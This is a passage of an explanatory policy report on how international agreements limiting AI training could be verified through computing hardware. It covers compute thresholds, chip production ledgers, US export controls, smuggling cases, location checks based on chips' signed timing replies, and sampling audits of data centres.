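# Verifying AI computing hardware: network taps, chip audits and deterrence

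## What would have to be checked, and why check computing hardware?

Verification, in arms control as in AI governance, is how one party to an agreement finds out whether the others are keeping it. Most proposals for verifying agreements on advanced AI concentrate on computing hardware, meaning the specialised chips that developers need in large numbers and the data centres that house them. No agreement of this kind binds the major powers. As the United States and China prepared for a leaders' meeting in November 2026, they planned talks on more modest matters, such as warning each other of serious incidents and sharing ways to test models. The warning channel was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

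One possible rule would forbid anyone from carrying out a training run above a set number of operations without declaring it first. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines nearly this rule as a bargain between Washington and Beijing. Training produces an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. The operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and their total is the usual measure of a run's size. Laws already use such totals. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in the US AI Diffusion Framework.

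An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips working for 100 days. A run of 10^26 needs 29,000 chips for the same period, and a run of 10^24 needs 290. The threshold therefore determines how small a facility inspectors have to worry about, and proposals differ widely on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a numerical threshold for an outright ban, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

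The field borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose hardware is inspected, and the verifier is the party that needs convincing. Between rival states, each government would normally be both. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes a prover who may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such a prover has to show that no large undeclared run took place anywhere under its control. It can do this only indirectly, by accounting for what its chips did until too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run.

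In the War on the Rocks case, a monitor might ask for the inventory of chips, the connections between them, how busy they were, the network traffic and the training workload itself. An adversary could use the same records to learn how fast the state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Much of the engineering in this field goes into proving compliance without revealing those things.

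### Why the chips

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power (compute). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is by far the easiest of these to govern, because outsiders can detect it, owners can deny access to it, anyone can measure it, and few firms supply it.

Computing hardware is practical to check largely because advanced AI needs so much of it. Leading models use thousands of chips at a time, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that training compute has doubled about every six months over the past decade. So many chips need a lot of power and cooling, which makes large sites hard to overlook. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according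 to the UN board. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used in advanced chip production, and that just three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They cite a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which is a large but finite number of physical objects to inspect.

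Code and model weights are harder to track than hardware. A trained model is little more than a file of weights, the numbers set during training. Shavit concedes that once a model has been trained in breach of an agreement, its weights can spread undetectably and run on consumer graphics cards. Verifiers therefore probably need to detect a violation before training is finished.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer tracking chips to tracking electricity or algorithms, because electricity has too many other uses and stored algorithms take up hardly any space. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Their main reason is that distributed training lets several sites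 share one run, so no single building has to look unusually large.

Chips do have one serious drawback for inspectors, which is that their permitted and forbidden uses look alike. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work points out, so an owner's assurance that a site does only inference is weak evidence by itself. Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on its configuration and how long it runs. International inspectors have dealt with that ambiguity for decades, but they had to check how the centrifuges were operating as well as count them.

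The method also cannot detect runs below a minimum size, because it does not cover all chips. Shavit noted in 2023 that firms had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his design requires. He also deliberately excluded consumer devices, since policing them would mean surveillance of private citizens.

### Four claims to establish

Suppose the agreement allows training runs above 10^25 operations only if the developer declares them and the model passes a safety test. A state declares one data centre with 30,000 H100s. It says that over 100 days, 10,000 of them did a training run of about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, another 10,000 ran finished models for customers, and the rest stood idle. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four subgoals, each addressing a doubt about this declaration.

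A developer may not have done the work as declared. For example, it may have used different data or trained a larger model. Subgoal 1A in their scheme is therefore to check that the declared work was done as claimed. An accurate declaration can still describe a violation. For instance, a developer might declare a model that never passed its test and hope nobody notices. Subgoal 1B is to check that the declared work meets the rules.

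In 100 days, the idle chips could have completed a secret run as large as the declared one. Subgoal 2A is to make sure that known data centres do nothing beyond what their owners declare. The state may also have another 10,000 chips in an unlisted building. Subgoal 2B is to establish that no such hidden data centres exist, including large collections of chips scattered over many small sites. If all four claims hold, then no large-scale breach took place.

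The scheme is most useful for finding weak points. A prover intent on cheating will choose the route where the risk of discovery is lowest, so Baker and colleagues put the strength of the whole regime at roughly that of its weakest part:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁ₐ, p₁ᵦ, p₂ₐ, p₂ᵦ)

If the verifier would catch nine violations in ten on the first three counts but only three in ten at hidden sites, the overall chance of detection is about three in ten, and better instruments in the known data centres will not raise it. The formula does not cover a prover who splits the violation, doing part of a run on supposedly idle chips and the rest in secret elsewhere. To address this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each subgoal at, for example, half the size that counts as a breach overall. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the check for hidden capacity to fail first as dangerous training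 comes to need fewer chips.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues then describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

1. Security features inside the AI chips log or certify what the chips run.
2. Network taps pick up the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors measure quantities such as power use, to see whether the declared work accounts for all of it.
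4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Interviewers question staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies gather evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted signals.

Each layer, once fully built, is meant to cover all four subgoals on its own, so that the regime can still work if one layer fails. With little preparation, states could start on the three layers that rely on people, though nobody knows how well these would work against a government with only a few, loyal accomplices. Governments will probably be able to circumvent the three technical layers until research has made substantial progress.

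A single mechanism addresses fewer subgoals than a layer does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a way to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The design serves subgoals 1A and 2A and supplies raw evidence for later checks under 1B, but it does not address hidden data centres. The table sorts the principal mechanisms by the claim each mainly supports.

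| Mechanism | Claim it mainly helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of chip production, chip registries, location checks | No hidden data centres exist (2B) |
| Satellite images and electricity records | No hidden data centres exist (2B) |
| Network taps | Declared work was done as claimed (1A); known data centres do nothing else (2A) |
| Replay: running a declared computation again to compare results | Declared work was done as claimed (1A) |
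| Tests of declared models, data and code | Declared work meets the rules (1B) |
| Bandwidth limits and power readings | Known data centres do nothing else (2A) |
| Attestation: signed statements by a chip about its software or identity | Declared work was done as claimed (1A); known data centres do nothing else (2A) |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | All four |

### How the field developed

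Shavit's paper of March 2023 set out the first detailed design. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep a transcript of each training run that could account for the snapshots, and governments would watch the supply chain so that nobody could amass chips in secret. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorted ten methods by how much cooperation they need, from satellite images, which a state can collect alone, to reporting functions that chipmakers would have to build in. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart wrote that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

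Two long reports followed in July 2025, the RAND paper and one from Oxford. The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. Work in 2026 has turned to methods that could be used sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats checks on exported chips as a trial run for later treaties. Experts still disagree strongly about the more ambitious hardware, and the UN board heard estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

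### Whether the rule is the right one

These checks concern only whether a party kept a rule. Baker and colleagues say explicitly that their methods do not show whether the rule makes anyone safer. A verifier might be certain that a model used fewer than 10^25 operations and still know little about what the model can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore want regulators to use such thresholds to select models for closer examination, and to decide on safeguards based on what that examination finds.

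Recent figures support this caution. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models, and said that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Measuring something other than compute also has problems. Kaplan discusses limits based on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but it does not reflect what the model later learns through reinforcement learning.

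backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. The worry survives that correction, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given capability requires. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold indefinitely. In their view verification can keep watch over the most advanced systems, so that governments understand new capabilities and can use them for defence before they spread. If that took longer than expected, states could slow the growth of computing power itself through rules on making and acquiring chips, which they describe as a costly option.

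## Can the world's AI chips be counted as they are made?

Every AI chip goes through a short series of factories before it is sold, and the companies that run them already count what they handle, at least for billing. An auditor with access to those counts could start an inventory at the factories, where there are few sites to monitor, instead of searching thousands of data centres later.

### From lithography machine to server

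Production starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon (wafers). The most advanced chips generally need extreme-ultraviolet machines from ASML, which ships only a few dozen a year, so an auditor could list each machine by serial number and visit it. The machines also log the wafers they expose. An auditor could use those logs to estimate how much a plant could have produced, but would not learn which chips it made, since the same machines also print phone processors.

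Most AI companies design their chips and pay a foundry, usually TSMC, to make them. In 2025 most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run. (Such labels name generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are more advanced.) An auditor at each plant could count the wafers going in and coming out. The auditor could also record which masks (the stencils for each layer of a chip design) the plant used on which wafers, to distinguish AI chips from other chips made there.

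Each wafer holds dozens of copies of the chip design, called dies, which the manufacturer tests and cuts apart. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory supply it as stacks of thin memory chips. A packaging plant then mounts dies and stacks side by side in a single package. An H100 contains one large die and five working stacks, so memory sales limit how many H100s anyone could have assembled. An auditor at the packaging plant could count the dies and stacks that arrive, the finished packages that leave, and the rejects.

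TSMC does much of the advanced packaging itself, but many other firms can package chips. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US export-control rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, lists 24 approved packaging and testing companies. Manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan or Dell and Supermicro in the United States then put the packaged chips into servers. An auditor could count the chips by serial number at this stage. There are typically eight Nvidia H100s to a server, or 72 of the newer B200s to a rack. Tracking the chips once they are on the market is a different task.

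### Keeping the ledger

With these counts, an inspectorate could do a simple sum:

chips unaccounted for = opening stock + production − retirements − declared holdings

A ledger for a single country would also need imports and exports. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium, and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". They have to weigh and sample powders and liquids, whereas chips can be counted one at a time. Small percentage errors still matter, though, because the totals are so large. The ledger below starts from the world stock of 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Its other numbers are illustrative.

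| Entry | Chips | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20,200,000 | ± 1,010,000 (5%) |
| Production during the year | + 10,000,000 | ± 100,000 (1%) |
| Retirements | − 1,000,000 | ± 200,000 (20%) |
| Declared holdings | − 28,900,000 | none assumed |
| Unaccounted for | 300,000 | ± about 1,030,000 |

The last line assumes that the errors are independent, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The combined error is more than three times the apparent shortfall, so an inspector who found 300,000 chips missing could not tell a secret stockpile from poor records. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the opening stock.

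Production looks like the well-measured entry, but wafer counts alone would not get its error down to one per cent. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies of area S on a wafer of diameter d is

N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of one die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and the H100's die of 814 square millimetres, N is about 63, or roughly 60 if the manufacturer leaves a small unused margin. Some of these dies will not work. The proportion that work is the yield, which manufacturers keep confidential.

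Suppose a foundry produces 100,000 such wafers and reports a yield of 60 per cent when the true figure is 65. It has made 3.9 million good dies but declared only 3.6 million. The undeclared 300,000 are about a hundred times as many as the 2,900 chips that could finish a run of 10^25 operations in 100 days.

A die with faults can also count as "working". Manufacturers routinely switch off the faulty parts of a large die and sell the rest, and the standard server version of the H100 has 132 of its 144 processing blocks enabled. A die too damaged for Nvidia's customers might still suit a secret government project. An auditor would therefore do better to ignore yield and account for every position on every wafer. Each die would be either registered or crushed in front of a witness.

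Counting memory stacks provides a cross-check. To turn 300,000 spare dies into complete H100s, a cheat would need 1.5 million memory stacks, which would have to be missing from the records of another company, quite possibly in another country.

The ledger would also have to count each chip model separately. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts an H100 at 15,832 and a B200 at about 36,000 on US regulators' scale of processing performance, so one missing B200 represents more processing performance than two missing H100s.

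### Registers and factory monitors

Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register in which each AI chip has a unique identifier and producers and resellers report every transfer. To catch diversion at the factory, a chip's entry would have to begin when the manufacturer tests the wafer, before the dies are cut apart. The entry could record the wafer, the die's position on it and the test result, and later the package, board and server. Manufacturers already keep much of this information to trace defects. The identifier can be stored in tiny fuses on the die, but a dishonest plant could burn the same number into two chips, and inspectors would notice only if they found both. Tampering during manufacture could also make a chip misreport what it is.

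Inspectors would need something to check the manufacturer's records against. Cameras and sealed counters could record wafers entering and leaving a plant, and inspectors could compare the totals with purchases of blank wafers and with lithography logs. The opening stock would have to include unfinished wafers, because a wafer spends months in an advanced plant, and finished dies, which can sit in storage for a long time before being packaged.

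The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would require such monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, locate existing AI chips, track new ones from production onwards and monitor their use.

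A reasonable start for the treaty's article on production would be to monitor memory production, die fabrication and every later step up to server assembly, along with key inputs such as extreme-ultraviolet machines. Members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval. This presumption would not cover chipmaking equipment, because a factory keeps producing chips while each chip is useful for only a few years, and a state might otherwise join, build up an industry and then leave. Members could not sell chips or equipment to non-members, which would give states a reason to join. If monitoring proved unworkable, the fallback would be to stop making AI chips altogether, though inspectors would still have to check that plants were making only other kinds of chips.

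The treaty would need a very exact count. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The 300,000 dies in the yield example would be enough for 18,750 groups of 16. Groups of that size or smaller would remain legal, so unless their owners had to report them, an evader could attribute a shortfall to many small, legal purchases.

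### What the United States already requires

Even without a treaty, the United States collects some production data to help keep advanced chips from China. Much of the impetus came from one case. Huawei used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain millions of dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC in 2023 and 2024, according to a letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. TSMC presumably counted the dies accurately but recorded the wrong customer for them.

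In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security required foundries and packaging firms to presume that any processor from the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer is a restricted data-centre chip, unless one of several exceptions applies. The bureau wanted tests that manufacturers could carry out themselves. A foundry knows which process it used, but contracts may stop it from examining a customer's design files, and even with the files it may struggle to work out how powerful the chip will be.

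One exception applies if the designer is on the government's approved list or qualifies for a looser "authorised" status. The others apply if a foundry that does its own packaging, or an approved packaging firm, attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The limits are somewhat higher in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The attesting firm estimates the number by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density that the process allows. The limit covers the whole package because a customer could otherwise order smaller dies and pay another firm to combine them.

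In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed these exceptions. Foundries and packagers can no longer rely on transistor counts if the designer or its ultimate parent company comes from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or a country already under US chip restrictions, such as China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a designer generally needs approved or authorised status.

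The rule also requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packager ships a restricted chip for a designer with neither status. Only companies from Taiwan and certain partner countries can qualify as authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this excludes Israeli designers unless they already have approval. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

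The effect on production was immediate. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC is halting some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, and is checking owners, packaging firms and shipping routes. Some Chinese designers could previously use its seven-nanometre process, but most will now have to use 28 and 40 nanometres.

The American rules, though, provide much less information than a register would. The 2025 rule introduced quarterly reports on authorised designers. For each designer, the foundry gives the company's name, address and contact, a completed vetting form, and the names, quantities and (if known) model numbers of the restricted chips it sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not ask for individual serial numbers, wafer starts or scrap.

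Foundries do not have to file these quarterly reports for approved designers. The original approved list has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, so the reports leave out most of the world's AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which applicants may keep authorised status for only 180 days. The reports may soon cover even fewer chips, because each designer that wins approval drops out of them.

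The November rule adds monthly reports on shipments to American-owned companies in the five newly restricted countries. Exporters who file them need no licence for those shipments. These reports are more detailed and, according to National Law Review, list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product name and stock number, the processing performance, the quantity and the date. A chip that goes from an American plant to an American data centre is not an export, so it would not appear in the reports.

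Another rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires companies that want to sell H200-class chips to China to state how many they have shipped in the United States. This gives regulators a self-reported domestic total for one product.

All these records go only to the US government, which can also change its requirements. Its announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce a related rule on AI exports left it unclear whether foundries still had to follow the 2025 requirements for customers outside China. According to Moolenaar's letter, they generally did so anyway. The November rule restores a clear worldwide licence requirement, but it gives Beijing no way to check how many chips American companies receive.

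### Where the count breaks down

A register started now would miss every chip already sold. Scher and colleagues would look for these chips through sales records, mandatory declarations, power data, intelligence work and short-notice inspections. The problem would ease over time as the unregistered chips age and growing production makes them a smaller share of the total. But old chips still work, so inspectors could safely remove one from the count only after seeing it destroyed.

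Chips from China's separate supply chain are harder to count. The foundry SMIC makes seven-nanometre-class processors for Huawei by exposing wafers repeatedly on older equipment, without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that are ASML's most advanced. A register of those machines would therefore miss this production.

Outside estimates of China's AI chip output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. Both estimates are forecasts, so they don't show how many chips China actually produced in 2026. Even a count of finished Ascend chips would not show how many dies SMIC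 had made, because Huawei also has a stock of dies from TSMC.

A government might also help its own manufacturers cheat, by keeping a second set of books or sending inspectors to the wrong building. At present, a secret run of leading chips would probably involve Dutch machines, a Taiwanese foundry and Korean memory, so hiding it would require falsifying records in several countries. That safeguard may not reassure Beijing, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are all American partners. It also weakens as countries move more of the supply chain within their borders. China is trying to build the whole chain domestically, and TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona.

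Where one state controls every stage of chip production, inspectors could not rely on suppliers' records to expose a false count, so they would need people and sealed instruments inside the plants. An undeclared factory would be difficult to equip in secret, but a declared one could switch some wafers from phone processors to AI chips by changing the masks. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every advanced production line, including those of companies that have nothing to do with AI and have trade secrets to protect.

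## Can chips be followed after they are sold?

A register of newly made chips starts to go out of date as soon as the chips change hands. Nvidia sells some of its AI chips directly to the companies that use them. Others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and scattered small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* explains that, under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's conduct only if they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips, although they must ask questions if an order contains suspicious details.

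Nearly all practical experience of following chips comes from the American attempt, since 2022, to keep the best ones out of China. This is easier than verifying a treaty, because the United States mainly wants to know whether chips have left the countries it approved. A treaty inspectorate would start from the same methods, though, and face the same tricks.

### How chips go missing

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling route to China in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in a third country, often Malaysia, imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them on and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

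Some smuggling starts inside the United States. Savov describes a network that allegedly relabeled H100s and H200s in American warehouses as an invented brand, "Sandkyan", in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. Prosecutors value the chips at $160 million or more, and one company owner has pleaded guilty. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with papers that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

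C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. At that price, $160 million would buy roughly 5,300 chips, more than the 2,900 H100s that could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in 100 days.

Nobody has a good figure for the total number of smuggled chips. C4ADS traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China, and says this is almost certainly an undercount because it included only chips named explicitly in the records. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, equal to about 10 per cent of China's capacity for training AI, and high-end estimates that would raise that share to 40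 per cent. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst and former Defense Department official, says in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China and that some are at military research organisations.

In October 2026 Nvidia said the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, according to the news site Infobae, which was relaying MIT Technology Review. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on 1 December that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them. But detected cases are only a lower bound on diversion. A treaty would also need to compare the missing chips with the number that could complete a forbidden run. If the estimate for 2024 is right, smugglers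 moved nearly fifty times 2,900 chips in one year.

The largest open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing. C4ADS puts the company's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the official chronology. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore's authorities jointly inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments' joint statement in November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed.

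Megaspeed says it complies with all export laws. Nvidia reported in December 2025 that its review had found no diversion, and Huang has since said that the company counted all its processors there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Press estimates of the hardware Megaspeed passed to Chinese companies range from $2 billion to at least $7.5 billion. After more than two years of investigation, an official site visit and a count by the manufacturer, there is still no agreed public account of where the chips went.

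### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite positioning looks like the obvious way to find a chip, but the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. Most proposals instead measure how quickly a chip answers a message. Brass and Aarne set out the method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them.
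2. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number was new, the owner could not have prepared the answer in advance.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

If signals travel at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no farther away than

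d = v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds the speed of light in a vacuum. A round trip of 12 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 200 × 12 / 2 = 1,200 km of the server. The true distance will usually be much shorter, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner has declared that the chip is in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a valid reply within 12 milliseconds shows that the chip is not there. This holds even if the owner has built a microwave link, which carries signals at almost the speed of light, 300 km per millisecond. The chip could then be at most 1,800 km from the server.

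A slow reply proves very little. If it takes 60 milliseconds, the chip might be 6,000 km away or in the next building behind a congested network. The owner can also delay the reply deliberately. *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems* states the general principle that a machine can appear farther from the server than it is, but not closer. The test therefore suits a rule that makes owners prove their chips are in approved places. Every registered chip would have to reply to some landmark quickly enough, and inspectors would have to follow up on any that were slow or silent.

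With several landmarks, each reply gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Extra delay only makes the circles larger, so they still contain the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes software that uses estimated distances to search for the chip's most likely position. This can give a more precise answer, but an owner could distort it by selectively adding delays.

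A chip's location is hardest to verify near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within 1.4 milliseconds, including the time it takes to sign the reply, to show that it is not in China. Verifiers would need many landmarks close to the data centres that worry them most.

The method fails if the secret key leaves the chip. An owner who copied the key could run the chip in Shenzhen while a cheap computer in Malaysia answered every challenge. Without the key, that computer would have to forward each challenge to China and wait for the signature, and the extra distance would make its reply detectably late. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with the chip in a laboratory might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical peculiarities of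 its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

Rival states would also have to worry about who installs the keys. When the US government checks exported chips, the manufacturer that installs the keys is on its side. If China wanted to check chips in Texas, it would have to trust that an American company had not kept copies of the keys or given them to the US government. China would also want its own landmark servers, because whoever controls a landmark can fake the timings.

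The engineering is otherwise fairly modest. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s, using ordinary rented Google servers as landmarks. Brass and Aarne estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. But a chip can respond only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. The system can't locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and many diversions happen during shipping.

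### Checking chips by hand

For a physical audit, the data centre first sends inspectors a list of serial numbers, a plan of its racks and its delivery records. The inspectors choose chips from the list, find them in the building and check that the serial numbers match.

A recent American case shows how someone can deceive inspectors. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the real servers were already gone when inspectors arrived, and the conspirators had set up non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that inspectors check their hosts' identities, test whether the equipment works and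 look for tampered labels. A stronger test is to power up a chip and have it sign a challenge.

Inspectors do not have to see every chip. Let q be the share of declared chips that are missing. A chip drawn at random is present with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all turn out to be present with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

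If 2 per cent of the chips are missing and inspectors check 150, the chance that all 150 are present is 0.98^150, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors will discover that at least one is missing about 95 per cent of the time.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing, so the same 150 checks work for a 2 per cent gap whether an owner declares 10,000 chips or a million. But that gap is 200 chips in the smaller fleet and 20,000 in the larger one, and a treaty inspectorate would care about how many chips are missing. It would need about 1,030 checks for a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 2,900 chips are missing from a million. For the same number missing from the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, it would need about 21,000 checks, which is a lot of work but possible. Sampling could not enforce a limit as tight as the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty, because finding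 a gap of that size would take more than three million checks.

The calculation makes some demanding assumptions:

- The list is complete. An audit of declared chips cannot find chips that nobody declared.
- Inspectors draw from the whole fleet. If they visit five data centres out of 50 and all the missing chips belong to a sixth, they will find nothing, however many serial numbers they read.
- The owner cannot fill a gap in time by borrowing chips from another site.
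- Inspectors recognise a fake. If they see through replicas only half the time, the 95 per cent falls to about 78.

Treating the draws as independent is also an approximation. Inspectors would not check the same chip twice, which slightly raises their chance of detecting missing chips. With 20 chips missing out of 1,000, that chance is about 96 per cent.

A single missing chip is weak evidence of smuggling, because chips fail and are replaced. A study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at an American supercomputing centre found that technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. If an honest operator failed to record a year of such replacements, inspectors checking 150 chips would find at least one missing about half the time. To help inspectors distinguish smuggling from bad bookkeeping, owners would need to keep their failed chips or have someone witness their destruction.

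A regulator could also sample the whole fleet by making owners send chips in for inspection. The regulator picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by courier to a nearby US embassy or trade office. With so little time, a chip already in China is unlikely to arrive. The regulator could lend replacements from a reserve stock so customers lose little computing time. Nobody has tried this for export controls, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can spot a swapped serial number.

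Surprise matters for ordinary inspections too. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the term "periodic" audits in the American chip-tracking bill because it would allow visits on a predictable schedule. An owner who knows the date can rearrange the racks beforehand.

### Costs and weaknesses compared

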